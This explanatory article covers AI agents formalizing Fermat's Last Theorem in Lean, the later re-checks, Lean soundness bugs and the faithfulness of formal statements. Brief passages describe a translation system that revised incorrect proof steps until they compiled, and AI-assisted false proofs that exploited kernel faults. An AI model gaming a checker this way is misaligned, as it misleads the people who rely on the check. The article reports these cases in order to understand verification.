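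Buzzard's description of one restriction seems at first to contradict Anthropic's. He wrote on his blog, Xena, that the new proof works only for p ≥ 17. Anthropic says that the argument taken from Mazur covers p = 11 as well as p ≥ 17. It uses an object called the cuspidal class, whose order is the numerator of (p − 1)/12 in lowest terms, and it needs this order to be greater than 1:

| p | 5 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 17 | 19 |
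|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p − 1)/12 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 1 | 4/3 | 3/2 |
| Order of the cuspidal class | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The argument could handle 11, but it fails at 5, 7 and 13. Buzzard was describing the whole proof, where this argument can leave out 11 because another proof covers all the smaller primes. In the nineteenth century Ernst Kummer proved Fermat's Last Theorem for the primes now called regular. The first odd prime that isn't regular is 37, so his proof covers 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. The flt-regular project had already formalized Kummer's case in Lean. The final statement covers every exponent from 3 upwards, and Lean wouldn't have accepted a proof that missed one.

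### Wrong estimates

The agents attached estimates to the open parts of the graph and used them to plan their work. Many were badly wrong, usually because they were too high:

| Task | Estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The rest of Mazur's argument | "1–3 weeks" on the morning of Day 5, shortened that afternoon to "days to ≈a week" | Finished at about 9:40 that evening |
| A step of Langlands–Tunnell about "new vectors" | "Weeks", at noon on Day 10 | Finished in two hours and 16 minutes |
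| Showing that certain coefficients are integral | A medium-to-large task | Followed in a few lines from two lemmas already in the graph, according to the agent writing the proof |
| A lemma about semistable curves | A few days | Depended on Ribet's theorem, which the project rated at months |

The agent that finished the second task explained that a proof it had written on Friday "already contained the hard representation theory in disguise". How hard a lemma is to prove depends on what else is in the graph, and on Day 10 the graph was growing by thousands of theorems a day. An agent that judged a lemma by how hard mathematicians consider it, or by what had been available a few days earlier, would overestimate the work.

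The lemma in the last row was too general. The Taylor–Wiles part of the argument needs a prime whose exponent in the curve's discriminant (a number computed from its equation) isn't a multiple of p. The lemma stated that every semistable curve of the relevant kind has such a prime. Proving that takes level lowering, and the work was expected to take months. For the Frey curve, a short calculation shows that 2 is such a prime. The discriminant is (abc)²ᵖ divided by 2⁸, so the exponent of 2 is 8 less than a multiple of p, and no p ≥ 5 divides 8. An agent discovered this while checking another agent's estimate.

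### False lemmas

Before anyone worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true. This often meant redoing some mathematics. On Day 2 the agents wanted to prove that no rational point on an elliptic curve has order 19. One lemma turned any such point into a rational point on the curve

y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15.

A reviewing agent worked through the algebra and then tested the list of rational points on this curve. At x = 5 the right side is 90, and both y = 9 and y = −10 make the left side 90. These two points and the point at infinity are the three on the list. The agent relied on published tables of elliptic curves for the claim that there are no others. The graph already contained that claim as a separate statement.

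Anthropic says that review caught several false statements early. On the morning of Day 9, for instance, an agent found that a statement was false as written. Other agents corrected it, and the whole branch that depended on it was proved less than three hours later. Only the false statement and its immediate surroundings had to change, which is an intended benefit of dividing a proof into a graph of separate lemmas.

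Reviewers also made mistakes. On the last morning, an agent approved a lemma after arguing one case in general terms. Another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the lemma.

The same thing happened again that evening, about an hour and a half before the end. The lemma relied on cancelling a multiplication: if r times F equals r times G, then F equals G. This is true of ordinary numbers but can fail on an elliptic curve, for the same reason that it fails on a clock. Twice 3 o'clock is 6 o'clock, and so is twice 9 o'clock, yet 3 and 9 are different. The objecting agent's counterexample moved one map by a point that becomes zero when multiplied by r, much as 6 becomes zero on the clock when doubled. The first reviewer admitted that it had got the cancellation the wrong way round. (Less than three hours earlier, an agent had caught itself making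 the same slip in a statement of its own.)

Without the second reviewers, provers could have spent hours on statements that nobody could prove. In a project of this size, a second reviewer who calculates instead of arguing seems worthwhile. But all the reviewers named in these cases were copies of the same model, so they may miss the same errors. Anthropic also doesn't say how many false lemmas reached the provers.

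### Thousands of theorems that close at once

The number of proved theorems was a poor guide to how close the agents were to finishing. On Day 1, they proved that the primes used in the Taylor–Wiles argument exist, which is part of how Wiles and Taylor repaired the gap in Wiles's original proof. They had proved about 2,100 theorems by the end of Day 2, including the 3–5 switch, and more than 10,000 by Day 6. On Day 7, the total in the tree fell because the agents had changed which statements the final theorem depended on. On the morning of Day 11, they still had not finished Ribet's theorem or the lifting theorem.

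By the end, the agents had derived most of the large theorems from smaller ones, some of them still open, so a single proof could complete many theorems at once. At 11:05 am on Day 11, the platform accepted the one remaining case of Langlands–Tunnell, which completed that theorem. At 10:00 pm, it accepted the last open statement in the tree. Within seconds, this completed level lowering, then the lifting theorem, and then Fermat's Last Theorem.

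The agents wasted few theorems. They used all but about 800 of the 30,300 that they proved, which compares well with the textbook project in which nearly half of the agents' tokens went to runs that crashed or restarted. Part of the reason is that the Fermat project had a single goal, so agents could see whether a statement lay below it in the graph. (The count of nodes hides a great deal of duplication inside the proof files.)

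### From 29,511 proved nodes to one proof

At 10:25 pm a team member asked in the chat whether the whole theorem was now formalized. A Claude agent replied that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

Caution was right because Prove2Me compiles each proof separately, so every file can pass even if the files don't fit together. Two lemmas might rely on each other, or a step might use a slightly different version of a lemma than the one somebody proved, perhaps because a definition had changed in between.

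The agent also described the planned recheck, which the team ran the next morning. It later followed this with checks on the whole proof at once:

| Check | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Recompile all 29,511 nodes outside the platform | A proof that the platform should have rejected |
| Compare the type of each proof with the statement of its node | A correct proof of the wrong statement |
| Compare the axioms of each proof with its listed lemmas | An assumption that isn't in the graph |
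| Follow all the arrows down | A circle of lemmas, or a branch that never reaches a proof |
| Build everything as one Lean project | Nodes that don't fit together, or a leftover `sorry` |
| Run the comparator | A final theorem that differs from the intended one |
| Run nanoda, the checker written in Rust | A mistake that only Lean's own kernel would accept |

The first four rows make a reasonable argument that a proof exists. In the recheck, each file could assume only the three standard axioms and the lemmas listed for its node. If the graph has no cycles and every branch ends in a theorem that uses no further lemmas, one can start at the bottom and replace each assumed lemma with its proof until none are left. But a separate program has to do this bookkeeping, and the kernel never checks the result.

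On 19 August the team compiled the whole tree as a single project, so that the kernel checked the parts together. This joint build fails unless the final theorem depends on exactly the three standard axioms and no `sorry`. It also derives Mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from the agents' version. The agent had expected the joint build to take about a week of removing duplicates, so this was another task that took less time than predicted.

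The comparator, from the nonprofit that develops Lean, confirmed that the theorem matches a reference file that imports only Mathlib, and it ran the entire proof through the kernel again. Nanoda also accepted every declaration. Anthropic had patched Nanoda to run faster. It published the patches and says they don't change the rules for checking proofs.

### Checks by people outside Anthropic

Anthropic first wrote to Buzzard while he was at a music festival in Wales with poor reception. He saw the subject line, didn't recognize the sender and assumed the message was from a crank. After catching up on his email, he compiled the code himself and ran the comparator, and both succeeded. He counted over 13.4 million lines, and the build took nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib's on a machine with 96 cores. Anthropic gave him access to a large enough machine, but other people had written the comparator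 and the kernel.

He also looked for cheating. The Next Web reports that he asked an AI agent to find every line in the repository that was neither a definition nor a proof, since other kinds of code could interfere with how Lean processes a file. The agent returned about 100 lines, and he read them and found that they defined a tactic for convenience. He considers it extremely unlikely that the agents finished the proof with a trick, partly because the code visibly develops the mathematics that the proof needs. The search is weaker evidence than the second kernel because the agent could have missed something, but it could catch a different kind of problem.

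Five days after the announcement, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a bogus one-screen proof with Lean's blue check marks beside it. A bug that didn't affect the kernel made this possible.

None of these examinations was refereeing in the usual sense, and the repository's documentation states that the proof "has not been refereed as mathematics". Readers don't need a referee to know that the theorem holds, but they have little to help them learn how the agents proved a given step in the middle. The agents had this problem too. About five hours after they finished the part that depends on Mazur, a human reviewer made a remark about it, and an agent had to reread the statements to work out which of Mazur's arguments they had followed. It was the one from his 1977 paper on torsion points, though the agent's impression was that people usually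 cite his 1978 paper.

### What it costs to keep

About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare its code with the Imperial project's and to say what might keep Claude's code out of Mathlib. Claude's answer is unflattering and gives many figures, most of which come from Claude alone.

Duplication is the most obvious problem. By Claude's count, about 40% of the theorem statements in the proof files appear word for word in another proof file. About a fifth of all lines in these files are exact copies, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. Because of how the agents divided the work, each one worked in a separate file and saw only the statements of other nodes. An agent that needed a small fact therefore proved it in its own file. Human contributors to a library would normally move such a lemma to a shared file after the second or third copy.

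The same independence accounts for much of the boilerplate. Lean's `simp` tactic simplifies expressions using a large set of lemmas, and a proof that uses it can break when somebody adds to that set. To prevent this, software put a preamble at the top of the files to switch off additions made elsewhere. These preambles make up 31% of the code by size.

The proof is also slow to check. A clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores with 512 GiB of memory. Lean stops any calculation that exceeds a limit, measured in "heartbeats", so that one proof can't hold up everything else. The project's general limit is 20 times Lean's default, and about 11,700 files set their own, in some cases 2,000 times the default or no limit. Mathlib had five such exceptions. In February, Buzzard had warned on the Lean community's chat that compile times would "go through the roof" if people lowered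 their standards and relied on machines to keep everything working. He thought the bill might be large, though he added that there was a lot of money in the field.

Upgrades are probably the largest continuing cost. Moving the project from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, changed 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files, and 5,672 of them (19% of all proof files) needed individual repair. Presumably AI agents can do most of this work, but somebody has to pay for it at every upgrade or leave the proof on an old version of Lean. The proof would still be valid there, but it would become harder and harder to use with new code.

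### Why Mathlib can't take it

Mathlib's maintainers want general theorems, each proved once, but most of Claude's theorems are restricted and many are repeated. The code also breaks the library's mechanical rules. Over 900 files exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines, compared with only two of Mathlib's own files. The helper lemmas have machine-generated names. The team removed all comments before publication because the agents had mixed mathematical explanations with notes about running the project.

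Someone could fix all of this and still have to wait for review. Mathlib had more than 2,600 open proposed changes in mid-2026, according to its contributor page, and around 3,000 by September, according to The Next Web, with over 600 in active review. Mathlib requires contributors to understand everything an AI wrote for them, and Buzzard, one of its maintainers, says it doesn't currently accept reviews by AI. Reviewers are reluctant to spend time on AI-written code because most of what they receive is poor. Joseph Myers, a regular on the Lean chat, suggested in February that half the work on a contribution may come after submission.

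Claude suggested that people write new versions of the most useful parts, such as Hecke algebras, modular curves and Néron models, using its files as a worked example instead of copying them. These are among the objects that number theorists have been missing, and they should be easier to define well with a working version to compare against. The new versions would still need human review, and Mathlib is short of reviewers' time.

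### What Buzzard thinks it shows

Buzzard wrote on Xena that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about mathematics from the proof. He had already been 99.9% sure that Fermat's Last Theorem was correctly proved, and he says that most number theorists were 100% sure. As far as he can tell, Claude followed the early literature faithfully and added nothing. Scholze reacted in much the same way to the second half of the Liquid Tensor Experiment.

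He was enthusiastic about autoformalization. If AI agents can formalize thousands of pages in eleven days, he expects people to start formalizing new research as it appears. He hopes this will make refereeing less painful, expose papers that rely on results "known to the experts" but never written down, and show whether his worries about the literature of the Langlands program are justified. The Fermat run is only indirect evidence for this, since the agents were following an argument that had a good survey and that mathematicians had studied for 30 years, whereas a new paper with a real gap would test them differently.

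He also told Anthropic that what AI systems produce is now "robust enough to be built upon", meaning that the proof has many layers, each resting on definitions and theorems that AI agents wrote earlier. This fairly answers his own doubt in 2025 that AI could write the definitions modern number theory needs. His claim holds for work within one version of Lean, but thousands of files needed repair after an upgrade, which suggests that other people would find the proof an unreliable basis for their own work.

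Buzzard received £1 million for five years and wondered whether Anthropic had spent more. The only public calculation is from The Next Web, which found that six billion output tokens would cost $300,000 at Claude Fable 5.1's list price of $50 per million. This leaves out the text the agents read, the failed attempts and the salaries, and Anthropic doesn't pay list price for its own model. Ordinary users can already formalize smaller theorems. Anthropic says its researchers, using three personal subscriptions and Prove2Me, took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

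### A shorter proof in November

Two months after the announcement, Martin and four co-authors (2026) reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that Anthropic had proved the theorem again, with 1,000 agents and without Prove2Me. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) that the second run took 28.7 hours, used about a third as many output tokens as the first, and produced a proof a seventh as long. Much of the first proof's length was therefore avoidable.

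Anthropic gave the agents a considerable head start by supplying the final theorem, 59 intermediate results to prove, the definitions, a short description of the classical argument and 47 lemmas that the first run had proved. The agents also ran on a newer model, an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. One lead agent directed the other 999. In its first ten minutes, it set up a shared database for tasks, plans and notes, which did some of what Prove2Me had done in August. The agents therefore didn't need Prove2Me itself, but they still relied on a shared record of who was proving what. The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the better model and how much from the 59 statements.

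The Langlands–Tunnell theorem was the last major part to be proved. One agent had earlier put the chance of finishing it below 1%. When little else remained, the lead agent assigned about 750 other agents to it, and they split it into 2,418 subtasks, nested up to ten levels deep. They proved it at hour 28.4, and Lean confirmed the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem 18 minutes later.

This second proof of the same statement is not an independent check of the first, since it came from the same company and reused some of the same lemmas and definitions. The August proof was soon no longer the largest in Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with Claude's help and written in about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the nonprofit that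 develops Lean said it had run the code through the checker and had "full confidence" in it. Mathematicians could read Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem before a computer checked anything, but Alpöge offered no conventional proof of the Riemann Hypothesis because he says it would be too long for any person to check.

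## What a checked final statement establishes and what it leaves open

Nobody could referee Alpöge's 17 million lines, so mathematicians checked everything else that might have gone wrong. They could work from four questions that Buzzard had posted on 12 November 2026, eight days before the announcement, to ask about any proof described as verified in Lean. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, the questions were whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean.

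For a reader deciding whether to believe the theorem, these questions come down to five conditions:

| Condition | How people check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel accepts only valid proofs | Run several independent kernels | A fault that the kernels share |
| The software around the kernel reports truthfully | Export the proof as plain data and check it in a separate program | A fault in the export or in that program |
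| The proof uses only accepted axioms | `#print axioms` or the comparator | A false axiom that somebody has permitted |
| The proved statement is the intended one | The comparator matches it to a reference statement, which people read | A mistake in the reference statement |
| The definitions mean what they seem to mean | People read them and test them on examples | A misunderstanding that the tests repeat |

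The comparator covers the third condition and half of the fourth. In a Lean community chat in May 2025, Jason Rute argued that if such a tool wrongly reported success, the developers should treat the error like a kernel bug, "something people are shocked about".

### Faults in Lean

A kernel is unsound if it accepts a proof of a false statement. In September 2025, a member of the Lean community said that, as far as he knew, nobody had formally verified Lean's kernel, although several people had written their own versions. The following summer, people using AI models found a series of soundness faults.

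A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean compiles it. Patrick Hulin, with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, found a fault that let a malicious program of this kind trick a kernel running in the same process. Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July 2026. They point out in the release notes that such a program could already cheat in more direct ways, and that the fault didn't affect checks made with the comparator.

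On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited a fault in Lean's kernel. It was produced with AI assistance and contained no `sorry`. (Take any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, otherwise triple it and add 1, and repeat. The conjecture is that you always reach 1.) Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The developers pushed a fix an hour later, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The independent checker nanoda didn't have this fault, but it had recently had a different one. Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both, so Lean's developers urged people who check untrusted proofs to upgrade nanoda as well.

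Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more, found with the company's internal models. Two were in the kernel and one was in the way Lean's runtime manages memory. Nanoda rejected the false proofs based on one of the kernel faults but accepted a false proof based on the other. The developers believe that lean4lean, another independent kernel, doesn't have that second fault. Lean 4.34.0, released on 14 September, fixes all three. The developers also added precautions, such as having the kernel check the rules it generates for new data types. Lean now requires a recent version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in older versions could lead to unsound results.

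Trail of Bits found a fault outside the kernel that made a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appear accepted. The axiom list exposed the fault, and the developers fixed it within days.

Volunteers writing ordinary proofs are very unlikely to trigger these problems by accident. All three of Selsam's faults, for example, need a deliberately constructed input. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, part of a public test suite for checkers, lists 4.28.0 and 4.33.0 among the versions with one of the kernel faults. Claude's Fermat proof originally used version 4.30, which falls between them, so its kernel probably had the fault too. This is a small worry because nanoda rejects the known exploits of this fault and accepted the whole proof.

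Hindustan Times argued that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another written in a different language. This is a good reason to run several kernels, but Lean's kernel and nanoda shared a fault, so their mistakes aren't fully independent. By November, stronger checkers were available for the Riemann proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes two, con-leche and con-ron, which come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. Those guarantees still rest on assumptions about logic and the computer running the checker. The verifiers ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the Lean files couldn't have interfered.

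### Statements that compile and say the wrong thing

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) has a good example of how easily a statement goes wrong. A continuous function on a non-empty compact set, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints, reaches a maximum somewhere. In Lean, the conclusion is:

```lean
∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

There is a point x in K where f is at least as large as at every other point. Now swap the two halves:

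```lean
∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The statement that for every point y there is some point where f is at least as large as at y is trivial, because that point can be y itself. Lean accepts both this statement and the intended one as well-formed. It also accepts a version of the intended statement that omits the requirement that K be non-empty, which is false because an empty set has no points.

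The trivial version is more dangerous than the false one because it will be proved at once. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls turning a valid claim into a false one "error induction", and a change of meaning like the swap above "semantic drift". It calls the failure "silent correction" when the source is wrong but the Lean version is true.

Silent correction of mistakes during translation matters most to someone who wants to know whether the original argument is right. In tests of *LeanSide* (2026), a system that helps students check their written proofs, experts judged that it had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. One main cause was that Lean wouldn't compile some incorrect steps, so the system revised them until they compiled, correcting the student's mistakes in the process.

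#### Where the 43% comes from

Chen and colleagues justify human review on Prove2Me partly by citing an audit that found only about 43% of proved statements faithful. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that figure for a much narrower case than the citation suggests.

The researchers took 378 short-answer problems from MATH-500, a standard set of competition-style questions. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. Another small model, with 7 billion parameters, turned each problem and its four most common answers into Lean statements, and a prover tried to prove them. This produced 314 proved statements, which a program sorted into groups. One person then read a sample of 45:

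- 40.1% were true arithmetic identities. All six that the annotator classified in this group were faithful.
- 33.4% were true statements of other kinds, for example about divisors. None of the six examined was faithful.
- 22.9% had the form X = X, and none of these was faithful.
- 2.5% looked false to the program, but those examined turned out to be correct statements that it had misclassified.

Weighting each group by its size gives about 43%, which seems to be the sum of the first and last groups. One of the unfaithful statements came from a problem whose answer is 129. The Lean version was only the claim that some number n is greater than 125 and equal to 129, and it left out the condition that made 129 the answer.

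The audit shows that a proved statement can easily be irrelevant, but its percentage is very uncertain. Even if only 61% of the arithmetic identities were faithful, a random sample of six would be entirely faithful about 5% of the time. Bourigault and colleagues call the audit diagnostic and warn that it used a single annotator and small samples. It would be a mistake to apply the audit's percentage to statements written by the much stronger models of late 2026, or to statements that a mathematician has read.

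#### Two answers to one question

*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes a test that would have caught the statement about 129. If a question has one right answer and Lean proves two different ones, the formal statement must be wrong. Here, the statement can also be proved with 130 in place of 129, since some number is greater than 125 and equal to 130.

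In the main experiment, the provers proved at least one answer for 46% of the statements and two different answers for 5.4%, so at least 12% of the statements with a proof were unfaithful. For statements written by GPT-5.6 Sol, the test flagged 1.8% of the problems. These are lower bounds, because an unfaithful statement may still allow only one answer, or the provers may fail to prove a second one.

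The researchers also gave 225 flagged statements to two AI judges. The judges agreed that 187 were unfaithful and 17 were faithful. When told that Lean had proved two answers, both reversed their verdicts on all 17. An AI judge that misses a mistake may therefore be able to explain it once shown the evidence, but that is little help when nobody knows the mistake exists.

*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes LeanTrail, a program that looks for the Lean counterpart of each theorem in a paper and reports separately whether that counterpart has a complete proof and whether it matches the paper. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) cites several audits of existing benchmarks that found missing or added hypotheses in code that still compiled.

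### Translating Lean back into mathematics

On Prove2Me, Chen and colleagues use a method they call "read-back" so that people who can't read Lean can check whether a Lean statement matches its source. A second AI agent gets the Lean statement and the definitions it depends on, but not the source. It writes out the statement's literal meaning in ordinary mathematical language, and a person compares this with the source.

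Their example comes from a problem of Erdős about writing n! as a product of different whole numbers greater than n and at most M. With n = 3 and M = 6, the number 6 works by itself, since 3! = 6. The unused numbers, 4 and 5, have the product 20, which is 6!/(3!)². The statement in Lean is that a set of these numbers with product n! exists exactly when one with product M!/(n!)² does.

The agent pointed out that the Lean code does not require the two sets to be complementary, as {6} and {4, 5} are. It also noted that an empty product counts as 1 and that n may be 0. Sources usually leave such details unstated, and a tired reader skips them. The agent also checked Lean's convention that dividing by zero gives 0, which makes "there is a number x with 1/x = 0" true. The convention makes no difference here, because (n!)² is never zero.

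Read-back would probably expose the faulty `Divides` from the first section, provided the agent unfolds the definition and writes "b equals a times some c, plus some r". If it writes "a divides b", the error stays hidden. Descriptive names make the second wording more likely. In the Erdős example, the agent could see that the theorem was called `complement_formulation` and had a comment describing it. Replacing such names with meaningless ones before the read-back might help.

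Translating Lean back into ordinary language can also introduce errors. Four of the 40 unfaithful steps in the LeanSide tests involved such a mistake. If the two agents are similar models, they may make the same errors of interpretation.

*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* automates the comparison by having an AI judge decide whether the Lean statement implies the textbook's and whether the textbook's implies the Lean one. If both hold, the Lean statement is faithful. If only the first holds, the Lean statement is stronger, which is fine because a proof that n(n+1)(n+2) is divisible by 6 also covers a textbook claim that it is divisible by 3. If the Lean statement doesn't imply the textbook's, the proof hasn't established what the textbook claims. Human readers can use this rule too, but using an AI judge brings back the problem of the 17 statements.

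### How much there is to read

The projects in the earlier sections differ enormously in how much a reader has to check before accepting the final theorem:

| Theorem | What the reader has to check | What the reader can ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Whole numbers, addition and powers | Elliptic curves, modular forms and 13 million lines of Lean |
| Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa | Finite sets of bit strings, their sums, subspaces and cosets | Entropy, Ruzsa distance and the search for the best pair |
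| Sphere packing in dimension 8 | Packings, density as a limit, the best possible density and the E₈ lattice | Fourier transforms, modular forms and 60,000 lines of Lean |
| Liquid vector spaces | Condensed sets, p′-measures, p-Banach spaces and Ext | Theorem 9.4 and the convex geometry behind it |

Fermat's Last Theorem has the longest proof but the easiest statement, which a school pupil who knows what a power is can check. Anthropic's later proof is a seventh as long, but the statement is no easier to check. The proof for sphere packing in 24 dimensions took about 120,000 lines, according to Scientific American, twice as many as the shortened proof for dimension 8. But a reader who has accepted the definition of density in dimension 8 needs to check only the Leech lattice for dimension 24.

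The length of the statement is also a poor guide, because what matters is how many definitions it depends on and how familiar they are. The last line of the liquid theorem is as short as the one for sphere packing, but it depends on several thousand definitions, including those of a theory that Clausen and Scholze had only recently invented.

Many people have used Mathlib's familiar definitions for other purposes and would probably have noticed a mistake in them. The Riemann Hypothesis benefited from this because Mathlib already had a one-line definition of it, which Alpöge hadn't written. That line mentions the zeta function, so the reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of that function. *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (Head Topics, 2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who checked the proof, tested the statement by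 using it to derive others known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

Some researchers already divide the work this way. For *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a paper on estimating models of dynamic systems from data, the AI assistant Claude Code helped write the Lean code, and the human authors reviewed the statements and checked how well they matched the original results.

### What a check is worth

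How much a reader gains from a check depends on how doubtful the claim was. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a check accepts every true claim and wrongly accepts one false claim in a thousand, whether through a fault in Lean or a mistake in the statement. If p is the reader's belief in the claim beforehand, the belief after the check is

p / (p + (1 − p)/1000).

For 10,000 claims of each kind, this gives:

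| Belief before | False claims before | False claims accepted | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10 | 0.01 | 99.9999% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 5 | 99.9% |

The check removes about 500 times as many false claims from the second group as from the first. Fermat's Last Theorem belonged to the first group, since Buzzard was already 99.9% sure of it. A proof that few people can follow belongs between the two. The referees of Hales's proof about stacking oranges spent four years on it and then said they were "99%" sure, according to Xataka.

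In 2018 Michael Atiyah, who had won both the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize, presented a claimed five-page proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Gizmodo's *Mathematicians Skeptical of Supposed Million-Dollar Proof* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who found it incorrect or at best far from complete. Experts had to spend time finding this out. De Moura, Lean's creator, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that Tao now tells strangers who send him a proof of a conjecture to check it in Lean first.

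Doubtful claims also need the most careful reading of their formal statements. If careless formalization let through one false claim in ten, belief in a claim that started at 50% would rise only to 91%. The error rate depends on who is looking for a proof. If each attempt at a false claim had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of slipping through, a thousand attempts, which an AI prover can make in an afternoon, would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

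### Proofs of new results by AI

Until September 2026, most large Lean projects formalized theorems that mathematicians already believed. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether smooth three-dimensional flows can break down under the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each.

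According to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, OpenAI had fully formalized its results in Lean. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems with Alpöge, had announced three results with Lean proofs. He held back a fourth because its verification hadn't finished. According to the post, mathematicians were now using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing an explanation others could follow.

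People in the Lean community ran OpenAI's proof, which has hundreds of thousands of lines, through checkers they had written themselves, and it passed. But when Superinteressante interviewed de Moura that autumn, mathematicians were still debating whether the theorem answers the original question. No kernel can settle this, because the debate is about the statement, not the proof. By November, Metz simply reported in the New York Times article *Cyber Defence* that the AI had needed less than a week to solve the problem.

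On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many have Lean proofs, and the company warned that results without them could contain errors. Readers therefore need to check whether each manuscript has a Lean proof and exactly what it proves. Any result without a Lean proof has only the standing of a result in an unrefereed paper by an author that sometimes makes mistakes.

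The Riemann Hypothesis is the clearest case, because Mathlib's maintainers had fixed the statement before anyone had a proof. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities jointly certified both the statement and the proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Sutherland had compiled all 175,187 modules and that the five main theorems use only the three standard axioms. The code also proves the generalized Riemann Hypothesis for the Dirichlet L-functions, but mathematicians also use that name for claims about other families of functions, so someone who read only "generalized Riemann Hypothesis proved" could easily overestimate the result.

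On 22 November the Clay institute still listed the Riemann Hypothesis as unsolved. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so no proof announced in the autumn of 2026 could have met them by December.

### Proofs that nobody understands

Alpöge admitted that he was presenting a complete argument before "having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". According to Mint, his work with AI produced over 250,000 pages. Mathematicians disagree about whether an argument like this serves the purpose of a proof.

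Those who think it does can point out that mathematicians have long relied on proofs they haven't read. No researcher can verify every result that new work depends on, so people trust certain authors and journals, which De Moura's interviewer at the Simons Foundation calls a "trust bottleneck". Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* describes how experts in one field often can't follow even the abstracts of another. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor, who can confirm that the accounts add up without understanding the business. They can also argue that a proof is useful even if nobody understands it. Mathematicians have proved many results of the form "if the Riemann Hypothesis is true, then …", and a correct proof of the hypothesis would turn them all into theorems.

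The other side wants a proof to explain why a theorem is true and to supply methods for proving others. Kontorovich told the Simons Foundation that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, but that it is up to mathematicians to decide what is interesting. In the comments on the Navier–Stokes post on Computational Complexity, one reader complained that OpenAI had solved the problem without advancing the science. Another asked whether the same was true of Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture. A third replied that Perelman had introduced techniques that others later used.

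The history of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa theorem supports this second view. Liao improved the exponent because he understood the argument well enough to see which estimate he could tighten. He could not have learned from the checked statement alone, with its exponent of 12, that 11 or 9 was possible.

The two sides mostly disagree about which purpose matters more, since a checked proof clearly serves the first but may not serve the second. If it doesn't serve the second, that may be temporary. Alpöge wants to understand his proof, simplify it and rewrite it for human readers, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already published a draft explaining its methods. As menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* says, making the new ideas usable is a separate task from verifying them. That task is probably easier once one knows the argument works.

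Hardly anyone would mind if a proof about software, such as a proof that a program is safe from attack, were unreadable. But the statement to be proved is much harder to get right than that of the Riemann Hypothesis, which mathematicians had agreed on for over a century. As Metz explains, somebody first has to specify how the program should behave, and designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it.
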